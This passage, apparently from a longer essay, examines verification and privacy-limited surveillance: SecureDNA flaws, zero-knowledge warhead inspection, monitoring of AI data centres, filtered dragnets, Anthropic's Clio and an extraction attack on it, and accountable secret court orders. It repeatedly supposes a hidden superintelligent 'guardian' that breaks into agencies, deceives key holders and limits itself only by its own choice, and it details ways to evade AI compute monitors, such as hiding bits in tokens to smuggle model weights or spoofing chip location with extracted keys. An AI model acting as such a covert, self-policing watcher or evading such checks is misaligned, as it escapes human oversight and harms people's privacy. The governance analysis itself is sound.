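SecureDNA has been available since late 2022, but nobody has to use it. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found no law that required screening. A customer could avoid screening by ordering from a company that didn't screen, or by buying a synthesis machine for less than $50,000. Screening depends on the company that makes the DNA, and customers of a participating company can't opt out.

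Sherman and colleagues also found that the keyservers and the database server couldn't be sure who was contacting them. An attacker who got a synthesis company to connect to a corrupted server could therefore pose as that company and get around the limits on searches. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixes this. But the SecureDNA Foundation still generates the secret key before dividing it, so anyone who secretly controlled the Foundation at that moment could presumably have kept a copy.

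### What a hidden guardian would have to control

In all these systems, privacy holds only while some share or key that the watcher needs stays outside its control. The number of shares matters less than who controls them. Five keyservers in five countries provide no protection from someone who has broken into three of them. An enclave could hold a share in place of an institution, but would protect that share only from watchers who couldn't break into the enclave.

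A hidden guardian that had broken into every agency and phone company could still run the Bandits protocol by playing all the parties itself, passing the records from one to the next, and decrypting only the numbers that matched. But it would have both exponents, so it could calculate 16^3 = 2 at any time. It could also skip the protocol and read the phone companies' original records, so any limit on what it saw would be self-imposed.

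If the guardian instead controls only two of the three agencies and none of the phone companies, it can't read the repository, because the third agency's layer of encryption is still on every record. To learn anything, it has to send the third agency a warrant that looks legitimate, and the third agency can refuse the warrant or delete its temporary key if there are too many matches. The third agency then limits a guardian it doesn't know about, so step 2 of the argument for an open guardian, that nobody can limit a watcher without knowing it exists, fails here as well. Step 1 still holds, because the limit depends on the third agency doing its part.

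The third agency may not examine the warrant carefully, though, because it believes that two other independent bodies have already done so. It may approve a doubtful warrant that it would have questioned if it had known that the outcome depended on its decision alone.

The guardian may also get around the third agency by obtaining the original records. Shares and keys protect the encrypted copies, but the originals usually still exist somewhere in readable form. A phone company has to know whom its customers call to connect and bill them, a DNA company has to read an order to make it, and an Estonian company has its own invoices. If the guardian breaks into one phone company, it gets all that company's records, including calls to customers of other companies, however well the agencies guard their keys. A superintelligence that could take over two government agencies could probably break into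 a phone company too, so it might not stay in this halfway position for long.

An open guardian could ask institutions to hold the keys, and they would at least know what they were guarding against. But as with a hidden one, the keys would restrain it only if it couldn't take them.

In the Bandits protocol, the phone companies supply the records and the agencies hold the keys. The owners of the 150,000 phones don't have to take part, consent or know about the search. A guardian that wants to limit itself with these tools needs the cooperation of a data holder or key holder it doesn't control, but not the consent of the people it is watching. The holder might cooperate because a court has ordered it to or because the guardian has deceived it.

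## Inspecting warheads and AI data centres, and the problem of undeclared activity

Some secrets are held by their owner alone, not by a third party such as a phone company. Only the state that built a nuclear warhead knows its design, and it has good reason to keep the design from rivals and terrorists. Anyone who wants to check the warhead without stealing the design needs that state's cooperation. An AI developer is in much the same position with its models.

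Treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed warheads, which inspectors could count through the silos, submarines and bombers that carry them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, expected later treaties to also cover warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Inspectors would then have to tell a real warhead in a closed container from a fake. This need is hypothetical for now. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), New START has expired, no nuclear arms control agreement is in force, and the number of weapons is rising again.

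### Comparing warheads without measuring them

The older proposal is an information barrier, an instrument that measures the warhead, hides the measurements and shows a green or red light. The host, meaning the state that owns the warhead, has to be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, while the inspector has to be sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement. Philippe, Barak and Glaser explain in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* why satisfying both is hard. The host would probably supply the instrument and could build in a hidden switch, and once the instrument has processed secret data, the inspector can't take it apart to check for one.

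*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in 2014 by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, describes an inspection that never measures anything secret. Their 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the two buckets match in all nine pairs, they probably match in the tenth too, so Alice empties one bag into each of the last two buckets and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't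 know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

In the 2014 protocol, bubbles take the place of marbles. A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays until someone compresses the gel, so the tube adds up the neutrons from several exposures. It has no electronics to tamper with. An array of these detectors behind a warhead, with a neutron source in front, would record something like an X-ray image, because the dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons. The host prevents that image from appearing by putting bubbles in the detectors beforehand.

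The host and the inspector first agree on the number of bubbles each detector would show with nothing in the beam, say 1,000. The host knows the warhead's design and works out that a detector behind one of the dense parts would collect only 400, so it secretly preloads that detector with 600 bubbles by exposing it to neutrons. A detector behind a thinner part, which would collect 700, gets 300. When the real warhead goes into the beam, every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, because the preload is the complement of the warhead's image, like a photographic negative.

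The counts won't be exactly 1,000, because neutrons arrive at random. They follow a Poisson distribution, so they scatter by about the square root of 1,000, or 32. This scatter could reveal the design. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in a detector every time, only the other 400 would vary, and the total would scatter by 20 instead of 32. An inspector who saw enough results could work back from the 20 to the 400. The preload therefore has to be random too, with an average of 600. The sum of two Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total then scatters by 32 however much the warhead contributes. The inspector could have generated the same numbers without measuring the warhead, and so learns nothing about the design from them.

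A warhead with some of its material missing lets more neutrons through. If the first detector collected 550 instead of 400, its total would be about 1,150, and the excess would be nearly five times the normal scatter.

### Why the inspector chooses the detectors

A dishonest host could preload detectors to match a fake, so that the fake also produces a flat picture. To prevent this, the inspection includes a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real, and the inspector decides at the last minute which preloaded detectors go with which item. If the host has prepared one set for the reference and another for the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will swap them, in which case neither picture will be flat.

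A cheating host passes one round half the time, two rounds a quarter of the time and five rounds one time in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in the slides *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth. The exact figure for five rounds is 1 − (1/2)^5, or 96.9%, which is the chance that a cheating host would have failed by then. The chance that the item is real also depends on how likely the host was to cheat in the first place.

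Testing many items together can replace repeated rounds. Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider 25 warheads and one reference, for which the host prepares 26 preloaded sets. A host that hides one fake among them escapes only if the inspector happens to give the fake the set prepared for it. This has a 1 in 26 chance of happening, so the inspector catches the fake 96% of the time.

Hiding several fakes is usually riskier for the host than hiding one. If s of the n items are fake, the inspector has C(n, s) ways to choose which s items get the fakes' preloads, and only one lets the host escape. With 13 fakes among 26 items, the host's chance of escaping is about 1 in 10 million. The chance rises again as the fakes increasingly outnumber the real warheads, and returns to 1 in 26 when only the reference is real.

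The protocol protects the design only if the host follows the rules. If the host cheats, the mismatch leaves a residual image that reveals something about the items.

### The 2016 experiment

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. The researchers exposed each item to a neutron beam ten times, for about four minutes each, and added up the bubbles. With no item in the beam, each detector would have shown about 1,191 bubbles.

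They inspected one item identical to the reference and four fakes. For each, they calculated how often a genuine item would deviate from the flat picture at least as much by chance:

| Item under the hood | Chance that a genuine item would deviate as much |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added or removed (two fakes) | At most 3 in 10^16 |
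| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching item produced an ordinary amount of noise, and three of the fakes were obvious, but the aluminium substitution was marginal. An inspector who rejected every item that deviated as much would also reject about one genuine item in 77, so Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

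The experiment showed that the physics works on simple objects, at one angle and one neutron energy, with no nuclear material. Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated a more complicated test object of concentric shells, about 19 centimetres across, and replaced its tungsten rings with lead. They set the test so that it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects, which inspectors would then retest. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed the lead less than 1% of the time.

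### How anyone knows the reference is real

Early on, Glaser described the requirement as modest, saying in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), "You just need to know that one warhead is good." Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for the American nuclear arsenal, thought this was the difficult part. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) concludes that the protocol moves the problem of authenticating a warhead elsewhere.

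A successful inspection shows only that all the items are alike. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that they could all be effectively empty containers. The inspector's random choice doesn't help if the reference is also fake, because every preload then fits every item.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest taking the reference from a deployment site that the inspector picks at random. A state that relies on its missiles to deter attack would presumably not put many dummies on them. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in slides also titled *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, consider dismantling some warheads as well, to confirm that their explosives would work. An inspector might then trust a reference because it could have been one of those selected for testing. Either way, someone has to guard the reference afterwards, because it must be present at every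 later inspection and the inspector must be sure that nobody has replaced it.

The reviewers also worried that information could leak even if the host is honest. If an item sits slightly out of place, the edges of its parts show up in the picture. If the exposure is too short, some of the preload shows, and an exposure of zero would reveal all of it. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake before they relied on it, but a rejection exposes part of the preload. A measurement may take tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors can't repeat it as freely as a computer repeats a digital proof.

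Shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles would remove the picture and leave only numbers. Marleau and colleagues think this could prevent much of the leakage, though they are not sure that the numbers alone would be harmless. In their slides, Glaser and Goldston propose photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host examines the detectors in private and releases them if they reveal nothing, and the inspector then compares them with the photographs. The film prevents the host from altering a result, but the host can still refuse to release one, and the inspector would have trouble telling whether it was protecting its design or had failed the test.

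Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) built a neutron imager that accepted a matching item and rejected a non-matching one (*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*). *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method that removes the need to authenticate digital hardware, but it still compares each item with a "golden copy" that somebody has already authenticated. Princeton University (2016), in its account of the 2016 experiment, listed authenticating such a warhead among the important open questions, and it remains one.

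### What the host has to do

The customer in the bar only had to tap a phone. The host of a warhead inspection has a much longer list of duties, which the various versions of the protocol spell out:

1. Declare which items are warheads and claim that they are identical.
2. Let the inspector select a reference, perhaps from an active missile base.
3. Seal the items in containers and bring them to the inspection site under a chain of custody that the inspector accepts.
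4. Agree on the bubble count, the statistical test and how much difference to tolerate.
5. Make and calibrate the detectors, and let the inspector take some home to check.
6. Measure its own warheads at every angle and neutron energy that the inspector might ask for.
7. Prepare the preloads in secret, with the right amount of random noise, and cover the detectors so that nobody can see the bubbles.
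8. Let the inspector call for an angle and an energy and assign the detectors to the items.
9. Expose the items to the neutron beam while both sides measure its strength.
10. Let the inspector count the bubbles, then clear some of the detectors and expose them again to show that they work.
11. Repeat the inspection if the inspector isn't yet satisfied.

The host has to do all this deliberately, and for an inspector it knows about. This is the clearest example of step 1 of the argument for an open guardian, that someone other than the watcher has to act. The host still needn't know everyone who will learn the result. Marleau and colleagues observe that in arms control, unlike cryptography, both sides may want to convince third parties. A hidden guardian could read the published results like anyone else, but it would be in the same position as the court with Mick Ali's tape, because flat pictures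 prove nothing unless the inspector really chose at random.

### Checking a declared data centre

Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. A country that signed one would want to know that data centres elsewhere were doing only what their operators had declared, but the operators wouldn't want to show a foreign inspector their models or their customers' data.

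Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves an AI data centre. A gateway on the cables hashes the data and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a separate secure facility, which reruns the declared computation and compares the output without showing the verifier the data. If the operator had altered its records, they would not match the hashes. Spot checks are enough because, if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however much traffic there is.

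An enclave requires both sides to trust the same chip. The gateway avoids this by letting each side supply some of the processors and watch the other's. It uses optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that copy the light from one fibre into another. The operator reads a copy of every message sent to the verifier and confirms that it contains the expected hashes and nothing else. The verifier uses another splitter to confirm that the operator's equipment hasn't changed the hashes on the way. Neither side can interfere with what the other receives.

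A dishonest operator might smuggle out the results of a secret computation inside ordinary traffic. Data packets have fields that can hold almost any number, and the gaps between packets can carry a code. The gateway therefore overwrites those fields and sends packets on a fixed schedule. The replacement numbers have to be unpredictable to keep the connections secure, but a side that chose them alone could use them to send messages, so the two sides choose them jointly. Each commits to a string of 1s and 0s before seeing the other's. The gateway then writes a 1 wherever the strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If either side picks at random, the other can't control the result.

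The AI's own answers are harder to check. Rerunning a model can give slightly different results because of rounding, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, and software already exists that makes the results exactly repeatable. But the gateway only checks data that leaves through the cables. It doesn't stop a secret computation inside the building, and a result that fits into a few bits could still get out.

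Through attestation, an enclave on an AI chip could sign a statement that the developer ran a certain safety test, left out a forbidden dataset or stayed under a limit on computing power. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 such mechanisms by readiness and places this one among those that still need research before they could support a treaty. Ansari describes the existing version as limited to one AI chip at a time. NVIDIA's newer servers already link several, but a large training run uses thousands. The operator also keeps the chips in its own building, and this kind of physical access let researchers steal attestation keys in 2025. Ansari argues that the realistic aim is hardware that shows when it has been tampered with, since no chip is likely to be tamper-proof against a state.

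A third check determines only where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Readings from several servers narrow down the area. The operator can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a total cost below $1 million over several years.

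This check locates only the key that signs the reply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that current chips probably aren't secure enough to resist tampering. Someone who extracted a chip's key could move the chip elsewhere and leave a cheap computer in the approved building to sign replies with the key.

| Check | What it shows | What the operator must install or allow | Readiness in 2026 |
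|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps (Cankaya and colleagues) | The declared work accounts for the traffic on the tapped cables | Gateways on all cables in and out, monitoring of the building, storage of all the data and its encryption keys, and spot checks | A design and a software simulation. A small team could build a demonstration in a few months |
| Workload attestation (Ansari) | A chip ran a certain program, or a computation stayed within stated limits | Chips with enclaves, approved software, and the release of signed reports | Needs research |
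| Location checks (Ansari) | A chip's key was within a certain distance of a server | Software on the chip, a network connection, and registration of each chip | Needs engineering but no basic research |

The operator has to cooperate with all three, though a chip maker could perhaps add the location check in an update without drawing much attention. Ansari finds that the tools closest to ready are mostly administrative, such as cloud companies' billing records and export controls. The tools a treaty would need most are furthest from ready. For example, a meter on each chip that counts its calculations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

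### What no proof covers

Every check described so far starts from a list the watched party wrote. A host could pass the warhead protocol on all 26 listed items and still have a 27th hidden in a tunnel. Glaser and Goldston distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness, meaning that no covert warheads exist outside it. They call completeness very important but do not cover it in their talk. Cankaya and colleagues' design likewise does not cover undeclared data centres.

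Better cryptography wouldn't reveal undeclared activity. A state with a hidden warhead can give exactly the same valid proofs about its declared warheads as a state without one, so inspectors need evidence that the state didn't choose to provide.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail first. They measure capacity in H100s, after an NVIDIA chip, and ask what a data centre of each size looks like from outside:

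| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on something that fits in a 12-metre container |

A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the threshold rests on this one study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more doubtful about satellites because they are unlikely to show whether a data centre runs AI or something else. Inspectors would probably have to check each candidate site another way.

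Sales records can show who owns the chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the others are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI had located data centres housing only 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out a deliberately hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

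Inspectors can also look for hidden capacity inside declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the building's design for concealed rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and using documents from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment.

Much smaller clusters may also matter. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The methods Scher lists for uncovering secret projects are mostly old ones, such as rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants and sting operations. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, so an agreement would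 have to cover smaller and smaller clusters.

### How much an open guardian could leave unwatched

None of these methods needs the consent of whoever is hiding something, but some need help from others. Aircraft need access to a country's airspace, power monitoring needs the electricity company's cooperation, and sales records come from the chip makers. Satellites need nobody's help, and an open guardian would use them in the same way as a hidden one.

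Where a data holder does help, the tools can still limit the search. Chip makers could encrypt the serial numbers of the chips they sold, and operators could encrypt those of the chips they registered. A variant of the Bandits protocol could then reveal only the chips that were sold but never registered. A company hiding chips would take no part, and the guardian would learn nothing about customers whose chips were all registered.

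An open guardian can also ask states to accept being watched. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use "national technical means", such as satellites, and prohibited interference with them. The superpowers would have flown the satellites anyway, but the treaties added a promise not to obstruct them, which a hidden guardian can't ask for. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has yet demanded such an inspection.

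The amount of surveillance that openness saves depends partly on how much people declare, but isn't proportional to it. Suppose operators declare 99% of the world's AI chips and prove what they use them for. The guardian then doesn't need to look inside those data centres. But it doesn't know where the other 1% are, so it has to consider every building that could house them. If it is worried only about clusters of 10,000 chips, pictures of roofs may reduce the candidates to a manageable number. If as few as 100 chips are dangerous, the building could belong to any of millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers, and the guardian would have to look inside many of their buildings or read many people's messages.

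Tracking new chips from the factory would make this easier, and it is feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips. Only chips sold before the agreement could then be missing, so the guardian could search for those once instead of indefinitely. Openness therefore reduces surveillance most where a dangerous activity is large, visible from outside or dependent on a few suppliers. Someone making a pathogen in a home laboratory declares nothing and can work in an ordinary building. Unless that person's orders revealed the work, an open guardian would have to search about as widely as a hidden one.

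## Limits a watcher can set on itself in secret

If an open guardian has to search for home laboratories about as widely as a hidden one, the hidden one may be no worse for privacy, provided it searches carefully. Without anyone's help, it could use a sensor that picks up only one substance, delete records after a day, or have a simple program read people's messages and pass on only the few that matter. As long as it keeps to such limits, people keep most of their secrets, whether or not they learn that someone was watching. This is probably the best reply to the argument for an open guardian. A hidden guardian still can't offer verifiable limits, which leaves the question of how much that matters.

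### Instruments that sense only one thing

Garfinkel's police dog is a simple example of a narrow instrument. The dog smells far more than explosives. A law review article, *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, notes that a talking dog might reveal what is in someone's bag, how healthy they are and whom they have recently met. But the dog can't talk, and it is trained to react to only one kind of smell.

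A methane satellite never receives most information unrelated to methane. It measures how much sunlight is missing at the wavelengths methane absorbs. Each pixel covers ground many metres across, so the satellite can find a leaking gas well but couldn't recognise a person standing next to it.

A hidden guardian could limit what it sees by, for example, installing sewer sensors that react only to smallpox genes. These sensors would give people some protection even if the guardian later changed its goals. It would have to build different sensors before it could learn anything else, and it could never recover what the old ones had not recorded.

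But few dangers give off such a convenient signal, and even a narrow instrument can be frightening. In 1984 US Supreme Court Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could instantly detect whether someone was carrying cocaine. If it worked through walls, police could drive around a neighbourhood and identify every home with the drug inside. Brennan thought the courts had a duty to stop this, even though the device would reveal nothing else about the homes. According to *Filtered Dragnets*, the closest thing now in development may be quantum sensors that can detect materials through walls and underground.

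### Software that reads everything and reports little

To find someone who is planning an attack, a guardian would probably have to search records and messages. Software can do the searching, and Garfinkel describes it as a screen between the data and the people who would otherwise read it. Software also lacks some human temptations. Analysts at the NSA, an American intelligence agency, apparently looked up partners and former partners often enough that the practice got a name, LoveInt.

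The law review article defines a "filtered dragnet" as a search of this kind that meets three conditions. The search must start from a crime, rather than a person, and look for whoever is responsible. It must tell the police nothing until the match is good enough to give them probable cause, the usual legal standard for an arrest. And it must withhold details that are unlikely to matter to the case. The article argues that such searches can catch more criminals while exposing fewer people, because they clear many who would otherwise come under suspicion.

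It is harder to say what the screen separates when the watcher is a guardian, because the guardian is software too. It could have a small program read and delete messages, passing only the matches to its main system. The main system would know as little about everyone else as a police officer who sees only the filter's output. But the filter, unlike the sewer sensor, has access to everything, and the guardian that wrote it could widen the search in seconds.

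The main danger the article identifies is the power police would gain. Nearly everybody breaks some law, and American penalties are harsh, so police who could detect every offence could choose almost anyone to punish. The article therefore argues for allowing filtered dragnets only if police use them evenhandedly, and arrests only for conduct bad enough to deserve prison. A hidden guardian might follow similar rules, but no court could enforce them. A filter that flags both people making pathogens and people who campaign against AI gives everyone it doesn't flag as much privacy as a filter that flags only people making pathogens.

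### Eight million false alarms

Suppose a filter wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Run on eight billion people, it flags eight million innocent ones. If 1,000 people really are making pathogens and the filter catches them all, only about one flagged person in 8,000 is guilty. The filter has to be far more accurate before a match means much:

| Innocent people the filter wrongly flags | Number of false alarms | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
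|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 8,000,000 | About 1 in 8,000 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 1 in 9 |
| One in eight million | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| One in a billion | 8 | More than 99% |

Several filters together can do better than one. If a second filter is also wrong once in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, only 8,000 of the eight million innocent people will set off both. A third such filter would leave eight. In practice, the same people tend to set off different filters. A microbiologist who brews beer at home may own a fermenter, read papers about viruses and order DNA, all for innocent reasons.

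Repeating the search adds more false alarms. If the guardian ran the first filter every day and its errors were independent from day to day, an innocent person would have about a 69% chance (0.999^365) of going a year without being flagged. Over that year, the filter would flag nearly 2.5 billion innocent people at least once.

An open guardian could ask the home brewer to explain the DNA order, and the brewer could prove that it contained nothing dangerous. A hidden guardian can't ask, so it has to look more closely. It might start with other narrow tests, but for some people it would end up reading their messages or watching their kitchens. If it still reached the wrong conclusion and wrecked the brewer's equipment, the brewer would blame bad luck and have nobody to complain to.

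Garfinkel points out that it is easier to measure how often a facial recognition system is wrong than how often a police officer's suspicions are. People can then have an informed argument about how many mistakes are too many. A hidden guardian could measure its own error rate just as well, but it would have to decide by itself how many mistakes to accept.

### Deleting records and needing them later

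A guardian could also limit how long it keeps records. The US National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) counts data as collected only once an agency has stored it for more than a few hours. By that definition, a guardian that read every message in the world, kept the matches and deleted the rest within the hour would have collected only the matches.

The report followed Edward Snowden's disclosure of NSA documents in 2013. A presidential directive had asked whether software could let intelligence agencies gather information about particular targets instead of collecting it in bulk. The committee concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection for questions about the past. When an agency identifies a new terrorist, it can find out whom that person phoned last year only if somebody kept the records. The committee treated the choice between privacy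 and the information that would be lost without bulk collection as a matter of policy, and did not conclude that bulk collection should continue.

A guardian would face the same choice, because after an outbreak it would want to know who had bought the ingredients months before. The committee thought that records held by others, such as phone companies, could partly replace an agency's own collection. An open guardian could leave the records with those companies and search them jointly. A hidden guardian that deleted its own copy would have to break in again, and by then the companies might have deleted theirs too.

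Deletion protects people from thieves and from the guardian later changing its mind. But outsiders can't tell whether the guardian deleted everything. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014) proposed a "trust-but-verify" approach in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* and built a prototype. This kind of check is useful to someone who knows the data existed, though it can't rule out other copies.

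The National Research Council also considered limits on use, which let an agency keep the data but restrict what it does with them. A guard program would control all access and allow only queries that fit the rules, such as a search for phone numbers that had been in touch with a known target in the past month. It would also log every query in a record that nobody could alter, for auditors to check later.

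According to the committee, the NSA already had strong controls on use but found it hard to convince outsiders of this, because secrecy kept the public from seeing the controls at work. The committee suggested letting the public inspect the software and the rules it enforces while keeping the data secret. It expected this to increase public confidence, but not to make it complete. A hidden guardian could run an equally good guard program, and the logs might help it catch its own mistakes, but the limit would still be self-imposed.

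### Summaries in place of conversations

The AI company Anthropic uses another kind of limit to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that finds patterns in millions of conversations without employees having to read them. It protects privacy at four points:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information.
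2. The system groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private information.
4. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

An analyst might learn that many people ask for help debugging code, but not who they are. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private even if it identifies only a small group, such as a village of 100 people. They checked the results for 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at that rate a guardian could summarise a billion for less than $500,000.

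The system is poorly suited to a guardian's main task, though. Tamkin and colleagues say that it can't identify rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. If only one person asked how to make a pathogen, the system would discard that group as too small, under the same rule that protects ordinary users.

Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy limits when it looks for people who break its terms of use. Clio then keeps small groups and skips the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic used Clio to find, for example, a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam. Users can't tell which version has processed a conversation, and they know there are two only because Anthropic described both publicly.

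Publication also allowed outsiders to look for weaknesses. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and found that an outsider could extract the user's medical history in up to 65% of cases. They chose Clio because it was the only such system with good enough documentation. Anthropic now calls Clio Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with it. Third-party auditors failed to identify any users during the pilot, but Annamalai and colleagues don't think the audit ruled out the weakness they had found.

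A hidden guardian would have to find such weaknesses by itself. It might be better at this than any outsider, but it would also be deciding whether its own work was good enough.

### A narrow filter and one known to be narrow

In 2021 Apple proposed checking photos uploaded to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse, with the user's device doing part of the work. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) explains that such systems compare fingerprints of a user's images with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The user doesn't learn what is on the list, and the company doesn't see images that don't match. If it works as described, such a filter is about as narrow as the police dog.

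The plan still drew widespread criticism, and Apple dropped it. Part of the problem was that users couldn't see the list. If someone had added a protest poster to it, users' phones would have behaved just as before. The fingerprints could also produce false matches. They have to stay the same when someone resizes or slightly alters an image, so unrelated images sometimes share one. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)*, a technical analysis of Apple's design, describes such matches as very likely.

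Scheffler and colleagues designed three checks that the public could use without seeing the list:

- Outside groups can certify that they have approved the list.
- The company can prove that a particular lawful image is not on it.
- Users whose images the system wrongly matched eventually receive a notice.

One general way to prove that a fingerprint is not on a secret list is to sort the list and commit to the entries in order. Suppose the list contains 12, 31 and 58, and the protest poster's fingerprint is 40. The company proves in zero knowledge that two neighbouring entries lie on either side of 40, without revealing that they are 31 and 58. If the list is in order, no entry can lie between two neighbours, so the poster's fingerprint isn't on it.

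Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software. But the checks would make it harder to change the list unnoticed. Suppose two companies use the same list and learn the same things about their users, but only one offers the checks. The company without them could later add the poster without anyone noticing. If the other company added it, it could no longer prove that the poster isn't on the list, and the outside groups' approval wouldn't cover the new list.

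A hidden guardian that scanned people's phones would be like the company without the checks. Nobody would think to ask it about the poster. But it could offer something like the third check by revealing itself years later and telling the people it had wrongly flagged.

### Secret operations by a known watcher

A watcher can also acknowledge that it exists while keeping its operations secret. American police do this when they want someone's emails. A judge orders the email company to hand them over, and often seals the order and forbids the company to tell the customer. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts.

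Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests, saw several problems with this secrecy. Courts forget to unseal old orders, targets can't appeal orders they don't know about, and neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance there is. Smith proposed that courts publish a cover sheet for each order, with basic facts such as the suspected crime and how long the seal would last.

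Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, use cryptography to take this idea further. In their design, judges, police and companies post to a public ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The entries are mostly commitments, the sealed digital envelopes that also hid the size of an order in the trading example:

1. When a judge signs an order, the judge posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires.
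2. The police send a request to the company. They post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that it agrees with a judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the police's entry before it hands over the data. It then posts a commitment to what it sent, with a proof that it sent only what the order covered.
4. Anyone can check the proofs. When the seal expires, the judge can open the commitment, and the public can confirm that the judge has released the original order.

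If the court refuses to open it, the refusal is visible too, as MIT News notes in an article about the system.

The courts can also publish joint statistics, such as the total number of orders sent to Google, without showing one another their own figures. Each judge splits their figure into twelve shares, much as the chemical suppliers did, and sends one share to each of the twelve regional appeals courts, which compute the total together.

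Frankle and colleagues measured how long the main steps take:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
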